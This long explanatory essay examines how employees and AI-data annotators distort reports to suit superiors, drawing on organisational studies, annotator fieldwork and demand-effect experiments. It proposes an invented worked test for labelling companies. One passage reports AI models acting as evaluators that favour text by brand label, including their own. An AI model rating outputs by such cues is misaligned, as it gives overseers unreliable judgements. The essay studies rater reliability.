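Athanassiades found that people with more autonomy in their work were less inclined to alter what they reported. Tourish and Robson (2003), in *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, cite a 1979 study in which students imagined themselves as subordinates. It found that the less power they had, the more they tried to ingratiate themselves. This is weak evidence about real employees, because the students only imagined having a boss. Tourish and Robson also give the example of Marks & Spencer, the British retailer whose profits collapsed in the late 1990s. Managers who reported directly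 to the chairman later admitted that they had avoided bringing him bad news because they feared his anger.

Most of this research on ambition and trust relies on self-reports, but an employee who tones down his reports to please his manager may well tone down his answers to a questionnaire too, especially one that his employer hands out. He may also not notice that he softens things. Even truthful people can remember the same conversations differently. In a 1996 study by Baron, which Tourish and Robson also cite, managers recalled receiving many more instances of criticism than their subordinates recalled giving, although the two groups agreed about the amount of praise. The subordinates may have forgotten some of what they said, or the managers may have heard criticism in neutral remarks, but nobody can tell without a record of the conversations.

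Surveys are weakest at detecting false figures. Researchers can ask people how likely they are to falsify a result, but to find out whether a particular number is false, they have to measure the same thing again, as researchers later did to check pollution auditors in Gujarat. None of the studies described here did that, so their evidence on distortion is mostly about people staying silent, with some about people softening their wording.

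### Proposals that stop halfway up

Company records show what managers passed on, so researchers who use them don't have to rely on managers' own accounts. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, used such records to test two opposite predictions. Some economists expected a middle manager to pass on more ideas when she has more superiors, because they will catch her mistakes. Organisational psychologists expected her to pass on fewer, because she fears criticism or feels she has no control over what happens next.

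The records came from a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees, which in 2006 invited all of them to submit ideas for improving products and processes. A middle manager read each idea and decided whether it was relevant to the local business, to the company as a whole, to both or to neither. Ideas she judged relevant to the whole company went to her superiors, and locally relevant ones stayed with her and her peers. Nobody rechecked the ideas she judged relevant to neither.

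Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 ideas and the decisions of 110 managers. They controlled for the type and length of each proposal and for the manager's age, tenure and similarity to the person who submitted it. Managers in more hierarchical divisions passed fewer ideas up to their superiors. One additional manager at a division's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas being passed up. Hierarchy made no visible difference when the same managers judged whether an idea suited their own local business, a decision that did not involve a superior.

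The study is limited because the company had only three divisions, and the researchers measured hierarchy by division while also controlling for each division's size. Two such variables can fit almost any differences between three divisions, so a division with unusually cautious leaders could look like one with too many layers. The contrast with the local decisions slightly strengthens the finding, but the 10% figure should not be applied to other companies.

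The records show that these managers stayed silent, but their silence may have had little to do with pleasing anyone. Reitzig and Maciejovsky considered and rejected the explanation that managers had learned their superiors' preferences over time and adjusted to them. The ideas were also other people's, and they were not bad news.

A laboratory experiment with 60 students supports this reading. In each round, a student saw ten ideas, five of them good, and could inspect up to six closely before deciding which to send to a simulated superior. Sometimes there was a second superior above the first. One group of students only shared in the company's profits. In another, students lost 400 units of the experiment's currency for each bad idea they sent up, to represent the fear of criticism. In the last group, they lost 200 units for every idea they sent up, good or bad, to represent the trouble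 of answering follow-up questions.

When every idea carried a charge, people with a second superior sent up about two fewer ideas out of ten than the profit-sharing group. When only bad ideas carried a charge, the reduction was about a quarter of one idea and barely significant. The psychologists' prediction held in both cases, but the trouble of sending up any idea mattered far more than the threat of a penalty for a bad one.

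This shows that people may keep quiet merely because speaking up is a nuisance. If every odd result an evaluator reports leads to three meetings and a request for more tests, he has a reason to report fewer of them even if he is sure that nobody will hold it against him, and protecting him from punishment would change very little. The result doesn't show that employees are unafraid of criticism. Students could avoid the penalty by sending up only ideas they had inspected, but they could not avoid the charge, and losing 400 units is not much like having a manager lose her temper.

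### A health service and its audit

Tourish and Robson saw what happened when unwelcome information did reach the top of a European health care organisation, which had 3,500 staff, served about 350,000 people and was being reorganised. The chief executive and seven directors ran it. Below them, newly appointed general managers each had to coordinate seven kinds of care in one area, while dealing with the seven directors who were also in charge of that care.

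Before the study began, the researchers met this senior team and explained how subordinates ingratiate themselves with their superiors. Every member agreed that the problem mattered, was determined to avoid it, and was convinced that staff already felt free to speak openly.

The researchers then surveyed 146 randomly chosen employees, interviewed 15 people and ran six focus groups. (The paper reports 36 focus group participants in its abstract but 23 in its methods section.) Employees rated how much information they sent on important issues at 2.8 on average, and how much they needed to send at 4.0, on a scale from 1 ("very little") to 5 ("very great"). The gap was widest for public confidence in the service, its funding and its fairness. First-line managers gave the highest rating for how much they needed to send, 4.2. Administrative staff, many of whom worked in the same building as the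 senior team, rated what they sent at 2.6.

These scores measure how much information people sent, but not how accurate it was or why they sent so little. Fear probably played a part. One interviewee described the chief executive getting "very shirty" with a colleague who had raised a minor objection at a meeting. But another employee had written to senior managers repeatedly and never had a reply, and a third said that there was no system for upward feedback. Tourish and Robson also concluded that the feedback that did reach the top was inaccurately positive. They based this on the interviews and focus groups, and on the contrast between what staff told them and what the senior team believed. They did not collect the reports that went up and compare them with the facts.

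The survey itself put some pressure on participants. The chief executive wrote to the people selected, and line managers had to release them to fill in the questionnaire. The researchers promised confidentiality several times, but they also told participants beforehand that they would treat "information sent" as a measure of feedback, which may have hinted at the answers the researchers expected. Psychologists call a change in answers caused by such hints a *demand effect*.

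In the interviews and focus groups, staff repeatedly and without prompting called the senior team "control freaks". When the researchers presented their findings at a workshop, one member of the team took the label as a compliment, saying it showed that people recognised the team's high standards. Others attacked the data, and one suggested that a survey would have to cover at least half the staff. A percentage estimated from a random sample of 146 people is usually within about eight points of the true figure, which is precise enough to detect widespread discontent. The managers consulted a statistician, who told them the sample was large enough, but they disregarded his advice.

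A better objection would have been that the people who turned up might differ from those who didn't. One manager nearly made this point, complaining that only people with gripes respond to such surveys. But the team accepted without discussion the favourable results from the same people, such as their high trust in their immediate managers.

Another manager argued that the report had to be wrong because "no one has ever made the type of comments to me". But the senior team would also have heard no such comments if staff were afraid to criticise them.

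This account covers a single organisation and comes from researchers whose work its managers had just rejected, so they may have remembered the workshop unkindly. But they also saw the same person give one opinion in private and another in front of her superiors and colleagues, which the surveys could not show. Before the workshop, a new member of the senior team had told the researchers that she regarded her colleagues as control freaks. At the workshop she repeated the team's view, at times as stridently as anyone. She later told the researchers that she disagreed with how the team had received the report. The team decided to suppress the report and take no action on it.

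## How annotation companies pass the client's expectations to raters

The senior managers of that health service worked in the same organisation as their staff, but in data annotation the opinion that matters most usually belongs to a client whom the annotators never meet. The annotation company therefore has to tell them what the client wants, which it does through written guidelines, test questions, agreement scores, reviews, deadlines and the threat of losing work. These can make labels more accurate, but they can also teach annotators to report whatever the client expects. Researchers and journalists have studied this directly among annotators who label data for AI, though the most detailed fieldwork concerns photographs and videos rather than chatbot answers.

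### Guessing what the client would value

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two annotation companies. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them per picture. The researchers interviewed 24 people, including managers at other annotation companies and staff at a Berlin firm that commissions labels. The paper describes three projects in detail.

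In one project, the Sofia team outlined the damage in photographs of cars, following step-by-step instructions from a Spanish client. Two people can reasonably disagree about where a dent ends. When the outlines differed visibly, Ali, the annotator who ran the project, called people into the office and worked with them for a few hours. Eva, the company's founder, said that problems came less from laziness than from different interpretations. Ali didn't know what the client wanted the outlines for.

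The Buenos Aires team had a project with hardly any instructions. A large local company had given the same trial task to several annotation firms and planned to hire the best. The annotators had to count the vehicles driving into a petrol station in a video and sort them into categories they made up themselves. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. They couldn't tell from the video. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, a quality analyst. This was sensible, because a category is only useful if it suits the client's purpose.

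The third project was different because it asked about facts. The Sofia team classified faces in what looked like private phone pictures, giving each a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities. Nobody on the team raised a question. When a researcher said it would be hard to tell whether someone was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said everything was clear. Eva said if they were ever unsure they would ask the client, and that "we usually obey everything that they say". But unless the client had records of the people in the pictures, it knew no better than the annotators whether a stranger was 64 or 66, so its answer would have decided the label without adding any information.

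At both companies, annotators with doubts usually raised them through a fixed hierarchy rather than settling them among themselves. In Buenos Aires, they asked a reviewer, who could ask the team leader, who could ask a quality analyst, who could ask the client.

Miceli and colleagues found that annotators hardly ever questioned the labels, and that fear was not the main reason. The labels usually seemed obvious to them, and the client knew what the product was for and had sometimes taken the pictures itself. Some people also thought that whoever paid for the labels was entitled to define them, and people with tight deadlines welcomed clear instructions. When the researchers asked what quality meant, people at both companies and managers elsewhere gave much the same answer: doing what the client expects.

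Some of this deference is sincere rather than upward distortion. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, was entirely sure of her interpretation of a client's instructions until the client told her team that the work was all wrong. She concluded that she "had been wrong all along". If she then labelled the way the client wanted, she was reporting what she now believed. If the client had been mistaken about a fact, promising her that the client would never see her labels would not have restored her earlier answer. A correction can therefore spread a client's mistake through a whole team even when everyone in it is sincere.

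The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies because they expected labelling decisions to be easier to trace there, so annotators elsewhere may defer less. The Sofia company proposed the interviewees, and another informant translated for some of the many who spoke limited English. Interviewees in that position may not criticise a client freely. Because nobody relabelled the faces, the study can't show how often a superior's answer was worse than the one it replaced.

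### Guidelines and rejected work

Under written guidelines, raters are rewarded for finding the rule that fits a case. This also improves accuracy when the client knows something the raters don't, or when a word such as "harmful" is ambiguous without a definition.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents that show OpenAI giving guidelines to contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. The contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise a set of responses. One guide asks for accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, so a rater who cared only about pleasing OpenAI would mark flattery down. Deference to a client can therefore make a model less flattering to its users. But raters still have to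 decide how much warmth is appropriate, and may well base that decision on what the last reviewer sent back.

The labelling form can impose an expectation too. In Sofia, the client's list of ethnicities had separate entries for Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces but none for Arab faces, although the annotators came from the Middle East. *The Data-Production Dispositif*, a 2022 study of data work, includes preset labels, task instructions and platforms that leave workers no room for comments among the ways clients impose their views on a dataset.

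In September 2025 the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who had spoken to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters judge the output of Google's Gemini chatbot. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts the article in full. One rater told Bansal that guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to enforce them consistently. In April 2025 GlobalLogic sent raters new guidelines that allowed Gemini to repeat hate speech the user had typed, as long as it did not generate any itself. Google said that its policy on hate speech had not changed. But a rater who still followed the old rule would now label such responses incorrectly, even if they understood them perfectly.

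Annotators learn a client's unwritten rules when their work is rejected. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars, along with 10 people who managed annotation projects and 12 who used the labels. One annotator had worked on a project to label roadside grass. The client rejected the work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction that the guideline didn't mention and that was hard to see in some pictures. The annotator objected that a self-driving car keeps 30 centimetres away from any object it detects, so the distinction didn't matter where a fence stood in front of the grass. His superiors dismissed this as laziness.

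The client may have had another use for the distinction, but the annotator was offering information about the task, and after that reception he had less reason to offer more. Only one of the 25 told the researchers about a suggestion that a client had adopted. That suggestion, to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labelling tool, did not concern what the labels should be.

Rejection matters more when it costs the annotator money. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compares annotators who worked on AI systems that look up documents before answering. Seven in-house annotators earned an hourly wage, while 40 external ones were paid for each conversation that passed inspection and might have to redo one that didn't. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may have affected the quality of the work. Paying only for accepted work improves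 accuracy when the reviewer can check the answer. Otherwise it rewards annotators for matching what they think the reviewer believes, like the bonus in Prendergast's theory of yes men.

### Test questions, scores and consensus meetings

Reviewing every label is expensive, so a company may instead mix in *gold questions*, tasks whose approved answers it already knows. A rater at Telus, another company that supplies raters to Google, said the company rated workers weekly on quality-control tasks but did not train them for the more complicated work. His account appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, which combines a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The union organises workers at Google's parent company and has an interest in showing that their conditions are bad. It tested the questionnaire on its members, then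 distributed it through social media and worker networks.

A gold question rewards raters for giving the approved answer, which makes labels more accurate if that answer is correct. But if the person who wrote the answer key preferred a friendly paragraph that gives the wrong date for a canal, a rater who rejects the paragraph because of the error fails the question and learns what the key's author likes. Companies can write better gold questions, but only where someone can establish the correct answer.

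Reviewers' checks also produce a score. At the Indian companies, one analyst checked every label from four or five annotators, a senior analyst checked a sample, and a project manager looked at the data before delivery. *Whose AI Dream?* reports that the accuracy rate was around 98% by then, and that some companies demanded no errors. One annotator said that mistakes affected the mood of "higher people". The accuracy rate largely measures how well the labels match the company's understanding of what the client wants. For labels on traffic lights, that understanding should be close to the truth. The rate is much harder to interpret for ratings of chatbot answers, on which even researchers often disagree. A GlobalLogic worker told the union's researchers that the company expected 97% accuracy although its instructions did not cover the range of responses that raters saw. If many of those tasks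 had no clear right answer, raters could reach 97% only by learning what their reviewers expected.

Scores can also make a justified objection a waste of a rater's time. A business expert who had worked at Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, said a non-expert had marked down their answer. Workers could appeal, but managers avoided the work of reviewing appeals accurately and advised workers to raise their averages by doing more tasks. This may have been good financial advice for the worker, but the wrong correction remained in the data.

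Agreement scores compare raters with one another instead of with an answer key. Suppose that 70% of raters overlook the wrong date and choose the friendly paragraph. A rater who spots the mistake will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time by answering honestly and 70% of the time by choosing the friendly paragraph. If 70% had spotted it, answering honestly would have earned the higher score. Agreement is therefore a good guide to accuracy when most raters can find the right answer on their own, but not when most of them make the same mistake.

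Some clients have done without such scores. In its 2022 work on RLHF, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne notes that it did not select raters by how often they agreed, and banned only a small number whose data were very poor. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the resulting agreement rate at 63%, compared with 50% if raters chose between two responses at random. The low rate may reflect careless raters or real differences of opinion about what is helpful, and a client that removes the dissenters will not find out which. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, object to the common assumption that disagreement is technical noise and call the result a "consensus trap".

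GlobalLogic's raters had to settle their disagreements in person. One told the Guardian that after she submitted her ratings, other raters received the same cases, and those whose ratings differed held a consensus meeting. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told the newspaper that people with more motivation or stronger cultural capital can sway such a group, though researchers also think working together can improve accuracy.

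Suppose two raters independently answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and they settle any disagreement before submitting a label. The client will always see perfect agreement. Both raters will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, and they will disagree in the other 32%. If the rater with the right answer can always show the other why, the agreed label will be right 96% of the time. If the more forceful rater always wins, and forceful people are no more accurate than others, it will be right 80% of the time, no better than asking one person.

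The rater described being bullied by a colleague, not a superior. Giving in to a colleague is upward distortion only if the rater does it because of what a superior would think, for instance because the company counts unresolved disagreements against both of them.

### Deadlines and lost work

Time limits encourage raters to do whatever is quick. GlobalLogic cut one rater's time per task from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each. Another GlobalLogic rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet estimated times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. One Telus worker said they had five paid minutes to check a video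 that could last three hours.

A hurried rater who isn't sure of an answer saves time by giving the expected one instead of looking up the correct one. Faster work lets a client buy more labels for the same money, but the extra labels won't help if hurried raters all take the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer response.

Daily targets can also penalize salaried annotators for rejected work. In India, companies raised these targets once most annotators could meet them, and one annotator's target rose from 30 images a day to 65. Rejected work did not count towards the target, so annotators had to redo it on top of the day's quota. Someone who gave an unusual but correct label therefore risked a longer working day.

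In December 2024, Google told contractors that raters could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the Guardian. This removed one honest way to avoid a difficult task. Raters were instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. The note can show that the rater was guessing, but only if someone reads it.

Pay can also favour a particular finding. A former Outlier worker described tasks in which raters had two hours to make an AI model fail, and earned nothing if they didn't succeed. This encourages persistence, and a reviewer can easily confirm a blatant failure. But in a borderline case, a rater who admits that the model behaved acceptably stands to lose two hours' pay. The worker didn't mention anyone exaggerating a failure, but the incentive would make a model look worse than it is.

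Workers also described losing access to work without knowing why. Of respondents to the union's survey, 31% had been suspended, in most cases without pay. Only 14% thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. One Outlier worker lost access for three months after a notice about violating community guidelines, and got it back when a friendly manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account for no good reason. A rater who doesn't know which label caused trouble may try to avoid anything unusual.

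Companies have a reasonable motive for some of this secrecy. Drawing on internal documents, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects look for contractors who let an AI do their work. The signs include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast completion. Reviewers must not tell suspects what gave them away, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, says it immediately removes anyone it has confirmed to be using AI. This protects the data if reviewers identify the right people, since OpenAI is paying for human judgement. But an honest contractor who writes tidily and works fast may put effort into seeming human instead of improving the answer.

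Some contractors don't want to please the client. One who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst, in the hope of sabotaging the models. A client therefore can't assume that every bad label comes from deference.

### How many labels changed

These accounts of pressure come from four continents and from people with different interests. The union's survey probably attracted workers with grievances, so its 31% is not an estimate for all US data workers. People who speak to reporters are probably unrepresentative for the same reason. However, *Whose AI Dream?* was written by three researchers who worked for Google, which buys ratings, and it also concluded that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators dictated their work.

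Employers describe more ways to speak up than the workers do. Wang and colleagues, whose NVIDIA dataset came partly from Scale AI, report that Scale AI offers its contractors 24-hour support, moderated discussion channels and an anonymous "speak up" hotline. Both sides may be right, since a hotline may be useful for reporting an abusive manager, but few people would call it about a single label.

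GlobalLogic declined to comment on the Guardian's article. Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Android Authority reported that Google had given TechCrunch a very similar explanation after the change to the rule about skipping prompts. If that is true, these ratings don't train Gemini the way preference labels trained InstructGPT. They could still affect it indirectly if Google uses the measurements to decide which version to release. Kirn Gill, a Telus rater, described comparing results from two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side. If raters had all learned to favour the same kind of result, the version that produced more of it would be rated higher. Google's statement also doesn't address whether the ratings were accurate.

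The interviews and leaked documents don't show how many labels people changed to suit a superior, or how many labels became worse. The way a company sets up a task can change the labels. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides, summarises an experiment with five designs for a labelling task. Depending on the design, annotators marked between 52% and 59% of the material as offensive and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. Pressure from a superior could have a larger or smaller effect than these differences in task design.

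GlobalLogic could probably answer part of the question from its own records. If it kept the ratings people submitted before each consensus meeting, it could compare them with the agreed ratings and ask an expert to check a sample of those that changed. On factual questions, this would show whether the meetings corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

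## Experiments that change what raters think is wanted

GlobalLogic's records could show how many ratings changed in a meeting, but not whether a rater gave way to please someone or because a colleague had the better argument. An experiment can come closer to separating these reasons. A researcher randomly assigns raters to three groups and gives every group the same items. One group hears that the requester prefers a certain answer, another hears that the requester prefers the opposite, and the third hears nothing. With random assignment, large groups should be about equally knowledgeable and careful, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the hint.

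Suppose 45% of raters choose the friendly paragraph with the wrong canal date after hearing that the client likes warm answers, and 25% do so after hearing that the client likes brief ones. The 20-point gap measures how much the client's apparent preference changes the raters' choices. Some raters may sincerely take the client's opinion as a clue to the right answer, so the gap alone doesn't establish upward distortion.

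Nearly all experiments of this kind are surveys and economic games, in which the person who wants a particular response is a researcher the participants never meet.

### Hints and favours

Researchers can't observe what participants would do if they had no idea what the researchers wanted. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) therefore hinted to one group that they wanted higher responses and to another that they wanted lower ones. If these hints are stronger than anything participants had already guessed, the average response they would give without trying to please anyone lies between the two groups' averages. About 19,000 people took part online in 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes.

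In the mild version, the researchers told some participants that they expected people who read these instructions to give (or work, or invest) more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. The two groups' averages differed by 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and in most tasks the gap was not statistically significant. In the strong version, participants read that they would "do us a favor" if they gave more, or less, than normal. The average gap rose to 0.6 standard deviations and was statistically significant in every task. When people shared money with a stranger, those pushed to give less gave 17% less than those pushed to give more in the mild version, and 42% less in the strong one.

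These figures translate roughly into preference labels. Suppose raters' leanings between responses A and B follow a bell curve, and they would split evenly without a hint. A gap of 0.13 standard deviations then means that about 47% choose A under one hint and 53% under the opposite hint. A gap of 0.6 means 38% and 62%. But if 95% would have chosen A without a hint, even the 0.6 gap moves the share only between 91% and 97%. A client's wish can therefore change far more labels when the choice is close than when it is obvious.

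Participants in the mild and strong versions were about equally good at saying afterwards which result the researchers wanted, so a difference in how many people noticed the wish can't explain the larger response to the strong version. Participants in the strong version may have felt surer of the wish, or found a direct request harder to refuse. In a further experiment, people did a task once without a hint and again with the strong request. About 65% changed their response in the requested direction, 30% didn't change it, and 5% changed it in the opposite direction. For the key-pressing task, de Quidt and colleagues estimate that pleasing the researcher was worth as much to participants as a 20% rise in the piece rate.

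Survey answers seem harder to influence. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) describes five surveys, with more than 12,000 participants in total, that repeated well-known political science experiments. One experiment tested whether people prefer news outlets friendly to their own party by asking respondents which of two news items they would rather read. The researchers told some respondents that they expected this preference. They told others that they expected people to choose outlets critical of their party, and gave a plausible reason. Across all the experiments, stating the hypothesis did not make the results fit it better.

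The researchers then offered some respondents a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the theory. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus raised the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by a borderline significant five points in another. Among respondents recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, it made no detectable difference.

Inattention explains part of this. Without any hint, a third of respondents could pick the purpose of the experiment from a list. In the first two surveys, stating the purpose raised that share by only 10 to 22 points. Helping the researchers was also difficult in most of the experiments. Each respondent saw one version of a story, for example about a possible attack on a country that was or wasn't a democracy, and had to work out which answer would widen the difference between the two versions. A rater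 who knows that the reviewer likes friendly answers only has to pick the friendly one. But difficulty can't explain the news experiment, where the helpful choice was obvious and respondents still didn't make it more often.

Later studies mostly found small effects as well. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested how far a dishonest researcher could distort a comparison by asking one group, as a favour, to go higher than normal and the other to go lower. In the laboratory, 236 undergraduates saw the request in red and heard it read aloud. People usually overpay for small chances of winning, and these students offered an average of $1.87 for a one-in-ten chance of $10. Those asked to go lower than normal still offered $1.74. The requests did not hide any of the well-known effects that the researchers tested. They could create a false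 effect only where no real one existed, and only in the larger online samples.

It isn't clear why the same kind of request affected people so much more in the earlier study. The students heard only that a "higher" or "lower" action would be a favour, which is vaguer than a request to give more money. They may also have cared more about the money at stake, though de Quidt and colleagues found that people responded to the requests about equally whether payments were real or hypothetical.

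The three online experiments in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers hoped to find, but not their judgements of a moral dilemma or their attitudes towards groups. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

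### Working for a reviewer

These results are reassuring for survey researchers, but a rater has much more reason to care what a reviewer thinks. Workers on Mechanical Turk need good approval ratings, and de Quidt and colleagues admitted only those with more than 95% approval. But a researcher has little cause to reject work over an opinion, whereas a reviewer can send back a label just because she disagrees with it. The experiment with the $0.25 bonus is probably the closest of these to a rating job. It shows that some people who ignore a stranger's wish will act on it when they are paid to agree.

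A survey hint is also easy to miss, because it is usually a sentence or two that people read once. A rater may receive corrections from the same reviewer for months, and raters who never learn from them may lose their jobs.

Even an experiment at a labelling company could underestimate the effect because of how raters are selected. The InstructGPT researchers checked how often applicants agreed with them and also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts, as Coyne notes. Raters chosen this way may already give the answers the client likes. If so, telling them the client's preference would change nothing, and a careless experimenter could mistake this for independence. Telling them that the client prefers the opposite is more informative, because only raters who were deferring should switch.

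People may also defer less in a job than in an experiment. A survey respondent can shade an opinion without penalty, but a rater who shades a factual label may fail a gold question, which has a known answer and is used to check raters' work. Many of the economic tasks have no wrong answer, so a participant who gives a stranger an extra dollar to please the researcher hasn't misreported anything. Raters may defer less than survey respondents on facts that someone will check, and more on judgements that nobody can check. This is a conjecture, because the experiments don't compare raters with survey respondents.

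### The nearest experiments on AI ratings

The experiments below are the closest ones on labelling or on ratings of AI outputs, but none isolates the effect of what a superior wants, because each varies something else. One that isolates this effect may exist elsewhere, perhaps unpublished inside a labelling company.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests raters for choice blindness, which is the failure to notice when an option they rejected is presented as the one they chose. The researchers swapped the raters' preferences, and the raters didn't notice. If a reviewer changed a rater's label and returned it for a written justification, the rater might therefore defend it in good faith. But nobody told these raters what a superior wanted, so the result concerns how weakly people hold some preferences, not whether they hide them.

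A brand name is another possible cue. A rater working for Google who sees that Gemini wrote one of two responses may guess which one Google hopes will win. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports large effects of brand names, but its raters were AI models. Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from about 11% to 51%, and Claude preferred its own text 60% of the time with true labels, up from 47% with none. A similar experiment with people would need careful interpretation, because raters can also use a brand to judge the likely quality of a response. To separate that effect from the wish to please a client, a researcher could keep the brands the same and vary which company the raters believed they were working for.

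*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit whether the conditions under which people label affect what they reward. It calls such bias "plausible and testable", and the same seems true of raters slanting their feedback toward what they think their superiors want to hear.

### Why consistency doesn't show honesty

A company can look for unreliable labels without hinting at what it wants by checking whether each rater is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two datasets. One, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot answers. In the other, which *PluriHarms* (2026) introduced, annotators in the United States rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt on a scale from 0 to 100.

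One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, about 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Some of these raters may have been careless, but the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Age, politics and other personal traits poorly predicted who was inconsistent.

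To measure how inconsistent each PluriHarms rater was, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the variance of all the rater's scores for one kind of harm, such as self-harm. They divided this by the variance of an equally large random selection of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's self-harm scores vary as much as their scores across a random mix of topics, and a ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores self-harm fairly consistently.

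On average, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters therefore raised the scores, and it also flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm.

The exact figure is uncertain. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly sampled five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Sampling only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with sampling from everyone, and sampling only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The rating scale may also create part of the link between consistency and severity, because someone who scores every self-harm prompt near 100 has little room to vary. The study also doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave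 open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

These results don't show that raters wanted to please anyone, because neither test varied what a superior seemed to want. The rater who gave the greeting three different scores might have been bored or had no opinion about it. The researchers attributed most such cases to the lack of a real opinion. Of the 44 pairs of PRISM scores in which a rater scored exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart, they placed 25 in this category, though they relied on their own reading of the content.

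A rater who knows that the reviewer likes friendly answers, and always chooses the friendlier one, would pass the test easily because they would make the same choice on every repeat and under every rewording. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that a rater can misread the criteria and still be perfectly consistent. A clear cue about what the reviewer wants could even make an inconsistent rater look better. If the person who scored the greeting at 10, 50 and 100 learned that the reviewer expected about 90, they might well give 90 all three times.

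Removing inconsistent raters could therefore leave a larger share of deferential ones. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 raters always follow the reviewer's taste and the other 80 give their own opinions, 30 of them inconsistently. If the company drops those 30, the deferential share rises from 20% to about 29%. A client that pays for consistency without varying the cue about what the reviewer wants may be paying partly for deference.

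### A worked test for a labelling company

A labelling company could run a test that changes the cue on purpose. In the example below, all the numbers are invented.

The company wants to know whether raters overlook factual errors to suit a reviewer's taste. It prepares 40 pairs of responses. An expert has confirmed that in each pair the friendly response contains an error and the brief one doesn't. Raters have to say which response is more accurate, so under the guidelines friendliness shouldn't matter. The company mixes these pairs with ordinary work, including pairs in which the brief response contains the error, so that raters don't notice a pattern.

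The company then randomly assigns 500 raters to five groups of 100. Two real reviewers with opposite tastes take part, so the company can describe them truthfully. It tells some raters that their reviewer will see their labels and others that no reviewer will. The company keeps both promises and doesn't count the test towards anyone's pay or standing.

| What raters hear about the reviewer's taste | Does the reviewer see the labels? | Raters' average share of wrong, friendly choices (invented) |
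|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 30% |
| Likes friendly answers | Yes | 38% |
| Likes brief answers | Yes | 24% |
| Likes friendly answers | No | 33% |
| Likes brief answers | No | 27% |

The reviewer's taste makes a difference of 38 − 24 = 14 points when she sees the labels and 33 − 27 = 6 points when she doesn't. Raters whose labels stay hidden have nothing to gain by pleasing her, so they presumably took her taste as a clue to accuracy or absorbed it without noticing. Subtracting this effect gives an estimate of 14 − 6 = 8 points for upward distortion.

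Raters who heard no hint still remember earlier corrections, so their answers don't show what they would do without a superior in mind. By the reasoning of de Quidt and colleagues, the figure for raters with no superior in mind lies between 24% and 38%, provided that the hints outweigh what raters already believed was wanted.

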